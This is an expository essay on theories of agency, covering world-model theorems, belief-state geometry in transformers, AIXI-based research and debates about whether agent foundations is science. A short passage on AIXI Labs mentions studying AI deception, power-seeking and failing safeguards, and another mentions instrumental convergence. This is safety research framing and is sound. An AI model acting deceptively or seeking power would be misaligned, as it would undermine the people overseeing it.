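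The proof supports a narrower claim than the title. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem applies only to the simplest of the best regulators and assumes they know the system's exact state. Suppose the room has two equally good fans, and a regulator picks one at random whenever the room is hot. This regulator controls the temperature as well as any other, but the state of the room doesn't determine its response, so it is not a model in the required sense. The theorem excludes such regulators as "unnecessarily complex".

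The conclusion is weak even for the simplest regulators. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that it means only that the regulator always responds in the same way to the same state. A regulator that responds in the same way to every state also satisfies it. For example, if a room's temperature is steadiest when the heater is always on, then an always-on heater counts as a model of that room, though nobody could use it to predict anything about the room.

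Researchers in artificial life have also built many simple agents that perform their tasks without any apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a replacement theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. An observer first decides which combined states of an agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The theorem shows that every good regulator has a consistent interpretation map, in which the agent's beliefs about its environment are lists of possibilities instead of probabilities.

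For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off when the room reaches 24 degrees and on when it falls to 20. While the thermostat is in its "on" state, the room is always between 20 and 23 degrees, so an observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is in that range. Similarly, the observer can interpret "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24.

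This theorem covers every good regulator because it allows empty models. If a cellar's temperature always stays between 10 and 15 degrees, a stone in the cellar counts as regulating it, with the single unchanging belief that the temperature is in that range. Allowing empty models explains the apparent counterexamples, but it also means the theorem predicts very little about what is inside a regulator. Virgo and colleagues add that the observer supplies both the beliefs and the standard of success.

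### Selection, bacteria and markets

A theorem about good performance matters in practice only if something makes real systems perform well. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, suggests that selection does this. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he points out that evolution selects organisms that reproduce and training selects neural networks that score well. He expects both processes to produce some of the same general features, and he calls results about such features selection theorems.

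Modularity is one candidate for what capable agents must contain. Organisms consist largely of parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with each other, and researchers have found something similar in neural networks. Wentworth thinks nobody has the right definition yet, and that theorems based on a wrong one will assume a lot and prove little.

His interest in agency began partly with *E. coli*. Biologists say that the bacterium gathers information, keeps a model of its surroundings and makes decisions, but their equations describe only its chemistry. A signal inside the cell moves away from its baseline when the sugar concentration changes, and returns when the concentration stays steady. A person can see how this helps the cell find sugar, but there is no general procedure for working out the cell's model and goal from the equations.

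Wentworth found that markets can fail to meet the conditions of the coherence theorems. These theorems state, roughly, that a trader who cannot be drained of money through a series of trades acts as if maximising the expected value of some fixed utility function. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, so Wentworth tried to work out a market's utility function. He then came across a result in economics that even an ideal market need not have one.

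Suppose the traders in a market together own 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later own 150 of each. An Apple share will then trade for more Google shares if the traders who like Apple have become the richest than if the traders who like Google have. The market's preferences depend on how it reached its present holdings, but the coherence theorems assume that preferences don't depend on history in this way. Wentworth takes this mismatch as a reason to look for better theorems about ideal agents.

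### Agents that cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent has to know to keep performing well when its surroundings change. A causal model specifies which things influence which others and with what probabilities, so it predicts the results of interventions as well as correlations. A falling barometer often precedes rain, for example, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make it rain.

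Suppose a forecaster bets every day on whether a field will get wet, and it rains on 80 per cent of days. Someone covers the field with a roof on a fraction q of days, chosen at random, and tells the forecaster q but not which days. The chance of a wet field falls to 0.8 × (1 − q), so a perfect forecaster switches from betting "wet" to betting "dry" when q passes 0.375. An observer who sees only the bets can find this switching point and calculate from it that the chance of rain is 0.5/(1 − 0.375), or 0.8. If someone starts setting a barometer by hand, the forecaster can go on betting well only by ignoring it, and from those bets the observer can infer that the barometer does not cause the rain.

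Richens and Everitt proved a general version of this. Their theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the agent decides optimally after any of a very large set of changes to the environment, including random mixtures of them. An observer can then use the agent's decisions to recover the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that influences the outcome the agent cares about, except in a few finely balanced cases. If the agent falls slightly short of the best expected result, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss some weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to decide well after such changes. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables,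 they recovered causal models from agents' decisions and measured how the errors depended on the shortfall.

The first assumption excludes bacteria, robots and most other agents, because their actions change their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites an extension of the theorem by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The assumption about optimal decisions is harder to relax. An agent that responds correctly to every change someone describes to it can already answer many causal questions, so the theorem's conclusion is partly contained in its assumptions.

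### Agents with many goals

Other agents stay in the same surroundings but have to reach many different goals. Richens and colleagues set out to prove that such agents need an internal model if they have enough goals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that they don't need one, because the world is its own best model.

The term "world model" has several meanings, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists, from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it in an exact sense. Their world model is an estimate of P, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every combination of the three. The theorem has these conditions:

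- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change.
- The agent receives a goal and always takes a definite action for that goal and its history so far.
- A goal can be a chain of up to n subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such chains.
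- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

An observer who can set the agent goals and see its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot can be either outside or inside a room with a sticking door. When it is outside, it can push the door, which gets it in with probability 0.7, or beep, which changes nothing. When it is inside, either action takes it back out. An observer who doesn't know the probability starts the robot inside and gives it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can push now and then get in on at most k of its next ten attempts at the door, or beep now and then get in on more than k of them. The first action doesn't affect the door, so it only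 shows which bet the robot has chosen.

If k is 6, the best robot has a 35 per cent chance of getting in at most six times and a 65 per cent chance of getting in more often, so it beeps. If k is 7, the chances are 62 and 38 per cent, so it pushes. The observer raises k one step at a time, finds that the robot switches at 7, and estimates the probability as (7 − ½)/10, or 0.65. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

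A less capable robot still switches at 7 if its failure rate δ is below 0.38. A robot with failure rate δ may choose the worse bet only if that bet's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the better one's, and the ratio of the two chances is highest at k = 7, where it is 0.62. The general bound is looser, allowing an error of 0.145 for ten attempts (a chain of 21 subgoals) and 0.046 for 100. If the robot achieves half the best possible success rate, the bound for 100 attempts rises only to 0.065, so an agent that often fails at long tasks must still contain fairly accurate information about its world.

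That information can have gaps. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound for 100 attempts is about 0.003, three times the probability. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the very next state may contain no world model. If pushing and beeping had identical effects, either would be the best choice for every such goal, and no one could infer from the robot's choices how likely those effects are.

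They tested the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 10,000 random steps, the average error of the estimates was 0.066 when the observer used goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on only 500 steps, the average error never fell below 0.155, however deep the goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last condition, but the method still worked because the agents performed well on average.

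However, these agents had been designed to learn a model of their environment and plan with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from choices alone, but it doesn't show that agents trained without an explicit model develop one. The theorem implies that they do if they are competent enough, but only in the sense that their policies determine the probabilities. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't imply that an agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet the theorem's conditions.

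The theorem is also an unusual kind of law because no agent could ever be a counterexample. If the method gave badly wrong probabilities, the observer would have to conclude that the agent was less competent than it had seemed. The theorem is still useful, because researchers can measure competence more easily than they can look for a world model. Active inference, for example, assumes that agents have such models, and Richens and colleagues offer their result as a justification for that assumption.

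Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the conditions, so agents may choose at random and may see only part of their environment. For random choices, he requires δ to be below one half. In the robot example, the two bets cover every possible outcome, so a robot that tosses a coin between them wins half the time without knowing anything about the door. The original proof uses choices among many chains, one for every order in which the robot could get in or fail, which makes 1,024 for ten attempts. Cifuentes simplified the goals by showing that two alternatives are enough.

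In all these proofs, the agent receives an explicit label for its task or its changed environment, and the observer extracts the model by varying the label. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* points out that an agent without such a label has to work out its situation from experience, so any information about the world must be in its memory.

### Belief states in a trained network

The theorems about goals guarantee that an agent contains certain information, but not where or in what form. For systems that predict, a theory from physics called computational mechanics suggests a form. It began as a study of the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, and it shows that predicting a process can be harder than generating it. Even someone who knows exactly how a process works still has to infer its present hidden state from the symbols it has produced.

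A belief state is a probability for each hidden state. Suppose η is a row of such probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing the symbol x. After x appears, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each other state with probability 0.05. It then produces its new state's letter with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075.

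At first all three states are equally likely. After an A, their probabilities are 85, 7.5 and 7.5 per cent. If a B follows, they become about 36, 59 and 5 per cent. If the B had come before the A, they would be 59, 36 and 5 per cent, so the order of the letters matters. Each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Seeing an A moves every point into a smaller triangle shifted towards the first corner, and the other letters do the same for their own corners. Each further letter shrinks the pattern again, so the possible beliefs form a fractal, with smaller copies of the pattern inside larger ones.

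Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next letter. The training data contained only the letters, not the hidden states. The network represents each position with 64 numbers. The researchers used linear regression to find the flat slice through this 64-dimensional space that best matched the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared in that slice. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

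A regression with 64 inputs might produce the desired picture by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data placed the other 80 per cent correctly. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it was not a product of the network's design.

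Mess3 is a weaker test than the picture suggests, because a forecast of the next letter determines the belief. For instance, the chance of an A is about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the probability of the first state. Any network that forecasts the letters well must therefore contain the belief in some form.

A second process avoids this problem. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, then repeats. Someone waiting for the first random bit and someone waiting for the second both consider 0 and 1 equally likely, but they have different beliefs about what comes later. The distances between beliefs in the trained network closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Differences in the next-bit forecast accounted for much less, with an R² of 0.31. The regression could recover the beliefs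 only by combining the numbers from all the layers.

This experiment could have failed, which is not a risk for the theorem about many goals. Computational mechanics implies that a recurrent network must retain everything about the past that matters for the future if it is to predict as well as possible. The implication for transformers is less clear, and nothing requires beliefs to lie in a flat slice. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with connections set by hand that predicts the second process perfectly without such an arrangement. Training could have produced a similar transformer, in which case the regression would have failed. Other work has since found the same belief geometry in recurrent networks.

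The processes in these tests had at most five hidden states and three symbols, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000. For real text, the beliefs would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network could store them only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. Their networks only predict, so the experiments cover one ability that agents need and leave out goals and actions.

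### Universal prediction and AIXI Labs

A language model must predict text from a vast range of processes, unlike a network trained on Mess3, which has only one to predict. It must also infer from the text so far which process is producing it. The ideal method for this is Solomonoff induction, which takes a weighted average over all programs that fit the data. If language models approximate it, they should be fairly good at continuing sequences generated by randomly chosen programs, even without special training. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of the ideal agent AIXI, predicted that they would be, and it appears that they are. Conversely, Peter Bloem found in 2025 that training networks first on artificial data from random computations improved their later predictions of text.

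Both results are encouraging, but almost any preference for simple patterns might produce them. Because the exact forecast is uncomputable, experimenters have to use programs that are short and finish quickly, and many reasonable predictors will predict the output of such programs well. A more severe test would use sequences for which Solomonoff's weights give different forecasts from other preferences for simplicity.

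Wyeth is now trying to extend this kind of theory from prediction to action. In July 2026 he and his colleagues set out the plans of AIXI Labs, a non-profit based in London. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, is its research director. The group intends to describe dangers and safeguards mathematically, as variants of AIXI, and then test the conclusions on agents built from language models. According to an AIXI Labs job advertisement, the researchers will look for risks that the theory predicts, such as deception or the pursuit of power, and report where their safeguards fail.

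The plan relies on the belief that agents that keep learning and pursue long-term rewards become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful. AIXI Labs concedes that this claim needs to be more rigorous. Its open questions include how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve, and how limited computing power affects the preference for simple programs.

A commenter on the announcement agreed that theorists can probably define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but said it doesn't follow that the systems companies build will do so. Developers train models on text, then reward them on limited tasks whose results are relatively easy to judge. They use the reward as a signal to produce some desired behaviour, and they favour training methods in which it works that way. AIXI, by contrast, aims to maximise the reward itself. In one reply, the group said that language models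 are the best approximation to AIXI that anyone knows of, and that it wants a theory of what they do.

If the experiments don't find the behaviour the theory predicts, there will be less reason to apply theorems about AIXI to language models. Wyeth has already had to revise his views because, according to the announcement, his earlier account of the limits of language models mostly didn't lead to correct predictions.

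## Whether the study of agency is science, mathematics or neither

Revising one's views after failed predictions, as Wyeth did, is ordinary scientific practice. Many others who study agents have no predictions to check yet. They prove theorems and look for better definitions, and their critics doubt that this work reveals anything about real agents.

### A hypothesis about symbols

The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1976) were sure they were doing science. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they treated each new machine or program as an experiment.

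Their main example of a scientific result was the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that builds, copies, changes and deletes expressions made of symbols, such as a chess program's description of a position. These expressions can refer to objects and to procedures the machine can carry out. The hypothesis is that any system with general intelligence, roughly the range of abilities that people have, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence.

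Newell and Simon compared their physical symbol system hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and to plate tectonics, which are general and refutable although neither began as an equation. Their evidence came from programs that solved puzzles and played chess, and from recordings of people who thought aloud while solving similar problems. They also pointed out that nobody had proposed a specific competing hypothesis.

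Neural networks later became that rival. A network's knowledge is spread across the strengths of many connections, and usually no single connection represents a cat or a chess move. Programs with hand-written symbols did well at chess and algebra but poorly at recognising objects and understanding ordinary speech. Networks that learned from examples overtook them at those two tasks, and today's language models are networks of this kind. If the first half of the hypothesis means that intelligence requires explicit expressions like those in Newell and Simon's programs, this history counts against it. The evidence is not conclusive, because many language models write out steps of reasoning and read them back, and researchers may yet find something like symbols inside the networks.

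A defender can also reply that every language model runs on a digital computer, which was Newell and Simon's standard example of a physical symbol system. This reply protects the hypothesis but removes most of its empirical content. If any digital computer qualifies, the first half is true of every AI system that runs on one, whatever its program does. The second half then follows from the physical Church–Turing thesis, since a universal computer could simulate a person. Only brains could still provide a counterexample, and people would first have to agree on what counts as a symbol in a brain.

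So a general claim about intelligent systems can be open to refutation and do badly when tested. But this claim was open to refutation only under a strict reading of "symbol", and its defenders made it safe by relaxing that reading. Anyone who proposes a law of agents today faces the same temptation to loosen the meaning of "agent".

### Momentum and fitness

Newell and Simon expected qualitative laws, but some later researchers have hoped for an exact theory. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this hope "realism about rationality" and doubted it because he thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than like momentum. Momentum is defined exactly as mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Biologists rely just as heavily on fitness, but they cannot write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because a full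 answer would have to describe the organism's body, genes and surroundings.

He based this mainly on how messy known intelligence is. People mostly reason by linking vague concepts and recognising patterns, which nobody knows how to formalise, and neural networks are no less messy. He admitted that people can solve many kinds of problem that evolution did not prepare them for, which suggests that intelligence has some common core. But he argued that animals can also thrive in unfamiliar surroundings, and that this does not make fitness a simple concept. He also did not accept AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, just as he would not call physics a simple theory of biology.

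Vanessa Kosoy replied that fitness is a poor example of something mathematics cannot handle, since it is the expected number of descendants and biologists routinely model evolution mathematically. Particular organisms are complicated because each is one arbitrary case among many possible ones. She compared them to the coastline of Africa. Nobody expects a simple equation to describe it, but geologists can still have a fairly simple theory of which shapes continents take. A theory of intelligence would likewise describe the range of possible minds and leave out the quirks of human ones.

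Ngo answered that intelligence is just as easy to define, as expected performance on a broad set of tasks, but that this would only give a way of measuring it, and he wanted a model of how it works. Kosoy also argued that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, because it determines which theories of physics we should believe, and that we should therefore expect a simple theory of it. Ngo replied that mathematics lets us analyse tic-tac-toe but is far more complicated than the game. His reply seems right, because a method of inquiry can be more complicated than the things it is used to study.

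Ngo and Kosoy also disagreed about what an abstract theory would be good for. Ngo said that a theory of evolution may predict that species adapt faster when predators are around, but does not help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy offered cryptography as a counterexample. In the 1960s it looked like a messy craft with little use for theory. Today designers can show that many codes are safe if a few well-studied but unproven mathematical conjectures are true.

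Another participant pointed out that algorithms often become more complicated as they improve. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, a more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a much more complicated one takes about n^2.4. The best algorithms for intelligence might be similarly intricate. Kosoy replied that a theory could still relate performance to an algorithm's complexity and the available computing power. She did not expect it to predict exactly what an agent will do, since a program that did this would in effect be running the agent. Her view fits Wolfram's suspicion that most systems can't be predicted without simulating them step by step, but it still allows for laws about broad kinds of agent.

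Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, accepted the comparison with fitness and denied that it was bad news. If agency is only as easy to model as fitness, he argued, there may still be something like the theory of evolution to discover. One part of that theory, kin selection, shows how much can rest on a concept that nobody can calculate from an organism's traits. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives tends to spread if

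r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number its relative gains, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is a half. A gene for giving up two offspring so that a sibling can have five more will therefore spread, because half of five is more than two. The rule covers insects, birds and mammals, and field biologists can look for cases that break it. Even if Ngo was right to compare intelligence to fitness, then, the law claim could be true.

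According to the notes in *Something like realism about rationality*, Demski also distinguished two things people might mean by an exact model of agency. One is knowing enough to build an agent from its parts. The other is knowing enough about agents in general to predict roughly what one will do before running it, and Demski expected this second kind of knowledge to be much more approximate. The same notes describe a narrower worry, that theories of rationality will always be too imprecise to build on. Electrical engineers can design transistors from physics, circuits from transistors and computers from circuits because each level is almost perfectly reliable. If each level of a theory were right only nine times in ten, a conclusion that depended on five levels would be right about 59 per cent of the time.

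In his response to Demski, Ngo conceded that he had used the word "real" carelessly. His concern was that describing people as having beliefs and goals, which works well in daily life, may become incoherent when applied to a mind far more capable than any person's. Nobody in the exchange could show whether the concept of an agent extrapolates well, as Newton's physics does until speeds approach that of light, or badly, as intuitions about falling rocks do in outer space.

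### Research without experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) placed his work somewhere between science and mathematics, as he studies a phenomenon in the real world but almost all his methods are mathematical. One of his two main reasons for not running experiments on agents is that those he is most concerned about, extremely powerful AI systems, do not exist yet. He expects them to be deadly by default, so he thinks nobody should build one for an experiment. He also thinks that existing AI systems don't show the behaviour he wants to understand.

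Altair's second reason is that he believes a lifetime among agents has already given him enough observations. A scientist usually observes a phenomenon and looks for the law behind it. With AI, he argued, researchers already know the laws, namely the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what will follow from them. For example, they want to know what fraction of AI systems will show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as money or power. In chemistry, by contrast, many theories of matter fit everyday experience, and chemists could choose among them only by experiment.

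He compared the work to the theory of computation. Archimedes could not have invented that theory, although people around him could calculate, because he lacked the idea of a computing machine. Once people had that idea, they could work out most of the theory without knowing anything about transistors. Computer scientists similarly worked out much of the theory of quantum computers before the machines existed.

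Altair described Turing as someone who studied computation to build better computers. Two readers, gjm and dsj, questioned this, and dsj recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. The title of Turing's 1936 paper supports them, since it names that problem, the Entscheidungsproblem. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version. If the readers are right, computability theory is a less useful precedent, because a theory whose practical value was a by-product does not show that researchers can produce one when they need it.

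In an earlier published conversation, Altair and Elizabeth discussed how people could tell that a field like agent foundations had succeeded. Elizabeth suggested that a good theory solves problems that had seemed unrelated, as plate tectonics explained both mountains and the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor. Altair expected success to come from removing confusion. Mathematicians accepted Turing's definition of a step-by-step procedure because it removed their confusion, and engineers accepted Claude Shannon's definition of information for the same reason. Neither Turing nor Shannon was trying to predict an observation. When Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations had yet reduced anyone's confusion, Altair said it had not. He also acknowledged that people can feel that their confusion has gone even when their beliefs make no sense.

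However, mathematicians had stronger grounds than intuition for accepting Turing's definition. Alonzo Church and others had proposed definitions that looked quite different but turned out to pick out the same functions. Proposed tests of agency have not converged like this. They give different results even for simple cases such as the thermostat, the bacterium and the chess program. Until independent definitions start to agree, or someone explains why they differ, the comparison with computation describes only what researchers hope to achieve.

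### The objections to Altair

In the longest reply under *Agent foundations*, an anonymous critic pointed out that researchers can already test their theories on two kinds of agent. People are generally intelligent and act as agents at least some of the time. Current AI systems are also partly agents, and experiments on them are cheap. If a theory applies to neither, the critic saw no reason to trust it about more powerful systems, which may also be messy when people first build them. The objection grows stronger as AI systems improve, because the systems available for testing become more like those that worry Altair.

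The critic also said that Altair lacks information about how far people and AI systems actually behave like agents. This point is hard to answer through theory alone, because a theorem about agents with consistent preferences applies to a person only to the extent that the person has such preferences, which has to be measured. The belief-state experiments on transformers show what such measurements can add, since theory had not settled their result.

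Another objection is that people remember the pieces of pure mathematics that later turned out to describe nature and forget the far larger number that never did. Computation may be a lucky exception, an intuitive idea that happened to have one clean definition. In the 2018 debate, one participant told a story about two groups of early astronomers. One insisted that planets must move in circles, and the other said that nature was too complicated for simple rules. The circles were wrong, but the people who finally explained the orbits worked in the first group's tradition of looking for simple rules. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically, and that sociologists studying happiness, or investors studying why companies succeed, have done better by trying things and watching what happens.

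The commenter aysja defended thinking from first principles by citing successes such as Einstein's thought experiments on simultaneity, Szilard's analysis of Maxwell's demon and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an irregular crystal. In a well-known version of Einstein's argument, lightning strikes both ends of a moving train, and an observer on the platform halfway between the strikes sees the two flashes together. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the front flash and sees it first. If light has the same speed for both of them, the passenger must conclude that the front strike happened earlier, so whether two events are simultaneous depends on who is measuring. Aysja added that most experiments also come to nothing, and that a few enormous successes can justify a method that usually fails.

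The critic answered that these theories became reliable only after people had checked them against observations, and that experiments are for discarding failed ideas. Altair and the critic were both partly right. Einstein's argument needed no new experiment, which supports Altair's view that progress can come from understanding old information better. But its premise about the speed of light had experimental support, and physicists accepted relativity because its predictions held up. The delay was even longer for Szilard's demon, which Toyabe and Sano's group tested 81 years later.

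Altair's reply to the critic was more modest than his essay. By "experiments" he had meant things like training neural networks, not every form of contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and he said he would work out how to apply his theory once he had one that made strong claims. After more than three years he did not have one, and he would not be surprised if it took several more years. Because there is no theory to test yet, his position is much easier to defend, but the research has also provided no evidence so far for the law claim.

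Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, a theory of elementary particles whose distinctive effects appear at energies far beyond any existing accelerator. In his view, both fields have chosen a subject that protects them from experiments, and both use observable phenomena mainly as targets to fit their models to. Altair objected that he wants a general theory of agency, including testable predictions about present systems. When Showell asked to see such predictions, Wyeth offered his successful forecast about language models and random programs, though he called the evidence very loose.

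String theory may offer some encouragement here. Another reader explained that the real test of a version of string theory is whether it gives the measured masses of the known particles and the strengths of their interactions, though these are hard to calculate from it. A theory can therefore pass or fail on facts that people already know. Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, gave an example from biology in which theorists set out to explain a surprising measurement. In the 1930s Max Kleiber found that an animal's energy use rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass, so that an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Decades later Geoffrey West and colleagues derived this pattern from the geometry of the networks that carry supplies through a body. Bagiński considered it an open question whether a theory of agents will develop like this or like the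 theory of computation.

### The demand for empirical grounding

In 2026 Fernand0 argued, in a series of online posts called *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, that the popular compromise of giving agent foundations more empirical grounding makes no sense. According to the posts, if agency is an abstraction with enough content to support a self-contained body of proofs, as number and computation are, the field needs experiments no more than arithmetic does. Otherwise, there is no such field, and any experiments belong to whatever subjects replace it.

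Under the second possibility, studying agency is like trying to explain blueness in the early 1800s. Lapis lazuli is blue because of how its atoms absorb light, and the sky is blue because air scatters sunlight. Experiments helped explain both, but they did not produce a science of blue. People who ask for more empirical grounding may therefore want incompatible things. One may believe in the field and want to remove its bad work, while another may want to break the field up and keep the useful parts. These two people would disagree about almost every decision on how to make the field more empirical.

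Fernand0 is right that the slogan can hide this disagreement, but the proposed choice leaves out most of science. Newtonian mechanics is a tightly connected body of concepts and proofs, and a textbook can present it without describing any experiments. But physicists needed Kepler's work on the observed orbits of the planets to arrive at it, and measurements of Mercury's orbit to show where it fails. Fernand0's argument is about what a finished theory of agents would contain, while the people asking for evidence mostly want to know how to find one and how to tell whether it applies.

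*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, an essay by the same author that is still under revision, proposes a more useful test: how different could a universe be from ours before a proposed solution to a problem about agents stopped working? For example, would the solution still work if the physics were different but the mathematics were the same? The essay applies this test to computation. A Turing machine can compute the same things in every universe, but the claim that only certain computations are practical depends partly on our universe, and how a particular chip computes depends on details of its materials.

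The test sorts the results about agents surprisingly well. The Game of Life can serve as the other universe, since it has no energy, heat or temperature. A theorem that competent agents contain world models would hold there for any agent that met its conditions, and Orseau and Ring's definition of an ideal agent applies there too. Landauer's bound has no meaning there, and neither does the speed limit for swimming bacteria, which depends on random knocks from water molecules.

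A result about agents that holds under any physics follows from ours only trivially, as mathematical truths follow from anything. So the more general a theory of agents is, the less it supports the claim that such a theory can be derived from physics. The results that do depend on physics tend to be limits on energy and speed, which apply to many things besides agents. There may also be results that depend on physics and are specific to agents. *My research agenda in agent foundations* lists as an open question whether features of our universe, such as the conservation of energy and the local action of influences, would make a richer theory of agents possible.

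### Standards that physics lacks

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised an objection that would stand even if researchers ran every experiment the critics want. He argued in *Mental Events* (1970) that describing people as having beliefs and desires involves a standard of rationality. Suppose a man says he hates coffee, then buys a cup and drinks it all. He might have lied, changed his mind, or needed to stay awake. An observer chooses among these explanations by asking which one makes the best sense of everything else the man says and does. If an interpretation made most of his beliefs contradict one another, that would be a sign that the observer had misunderstood him, not that he was very irrational.

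Davidson wrote in *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974) that the conditions of coherence and rationality we apply when describing minds "have no echo in physical theory". A physicist can measure the temperature of a gas, for example, without asking whether the gas is rational. Davidson accepted that every mental event is also a physical event. But because mental and physical descriptions answer to different standards, he concluded that only rough generalisations connect them, not strict laws. He had tried to measure beliefs and preferences himself in the 1950s, when he ran experiments with Patrick Suppes on choices between gambles.

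One reply uses Davidson's own comparison with measuring length, which also depends on standards that nobody gives up lightly. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. Someone who found otherwise would conclude that the measurement was wrong. Length is still a physical quantity, so such a standard cannot by itself keep agency out of science. Davidson answers that the standard for length already belongs to physics, while the standard for beliefs does not.

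The formal tests of agency suggest a different reply, that an observer can use a standard of rationality and still test empirically whether a system meets it. Orseau and colleagues treat rationality as a hypothesis about the system, and the evidence may better support the hypothesis that the system is a device. This does not give physics its own standard of rationality, but the measurability claim does not require one. Davidson's argument also concerns creatures with beliefs in the full human sense, and he doubted that anything without language has them, so it has little bearing on a law about bacteria.

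### Ideal agents and existing agents

The normative objection is more damaging to theories that don't say whether they describe how agents ought to act or how they do act. *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* points out that the two aims call for different kinds of proof. Designing an ideal agent requires only one design with the desired properties, while understanding existing agents requires a result about every system of a certain kind. Logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, was a major success for the first aim. But it explains almost nothing about bacteria or cats, which probably don't use such a method.

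*Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (mattmacdermott, 2023) later proposes treating the normative and descriptive study of agency as two bodies of work. The normative branch aims to find a version of AIXI that could exist inside its own world. Its questions include how such an agent should make decisions and how it can trust its successors. The descriptive branch starts from a system not yet described as an agent, such as a model of a squirrel's cells or the connection strengths of a neural network, and tries to infer its goals and how it represents the world. Kenton and colleagues' work belongs to this branch.

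Most problems in the normative branch have a rough counterpart in the descriptive branch, and vice versa, but *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* identifies an exception. Only the descriptive branch has to ask which parts of the world contain agents, and whether models of them will be as accurate as those of physics or only as accurate as those of economics. The essay also expresses doubt that understanding all agents is just a harder version of building one. For example, designing a perfect chess program is a different task from summarising how an arbitrary program plays, which someone could attempt without knowing the rules of chess.

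A betting rule called the Kelly criterion shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose that a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. To have the highest average winnings, the gambler should stake everything on heads every time, because each bet then multiplies the average by 1.2. But the chance of surviving 100 such bets is less than one in 10^22. Money grows fastest in the long run for someone who stakes a fraction

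f = p − (1 − p)

of it each time, where p is the chance of winning. Here f is 0.6 − 0.4, or a fifth. After 100 bets this gambler typically has about 7.5 times the original sum.

In a large population of gamblers, most of the money will eventually belong to those who stake about a fifth of their money on each bet. An economist could predict this, and a survey could refute it, without anyone deciding whether people should care about average winnings or long-run growth. A descriptive law of agents could have the same form if evolution, training or bankruptcy removes the systems that break it. This weakens Davidson's objection, because selection can make physical systems conform to a standard that appears nowhere in physics. But the selection must actually happen, and we can't assume that an agent is rational just because that would make a theory of ideal agents easier to use.

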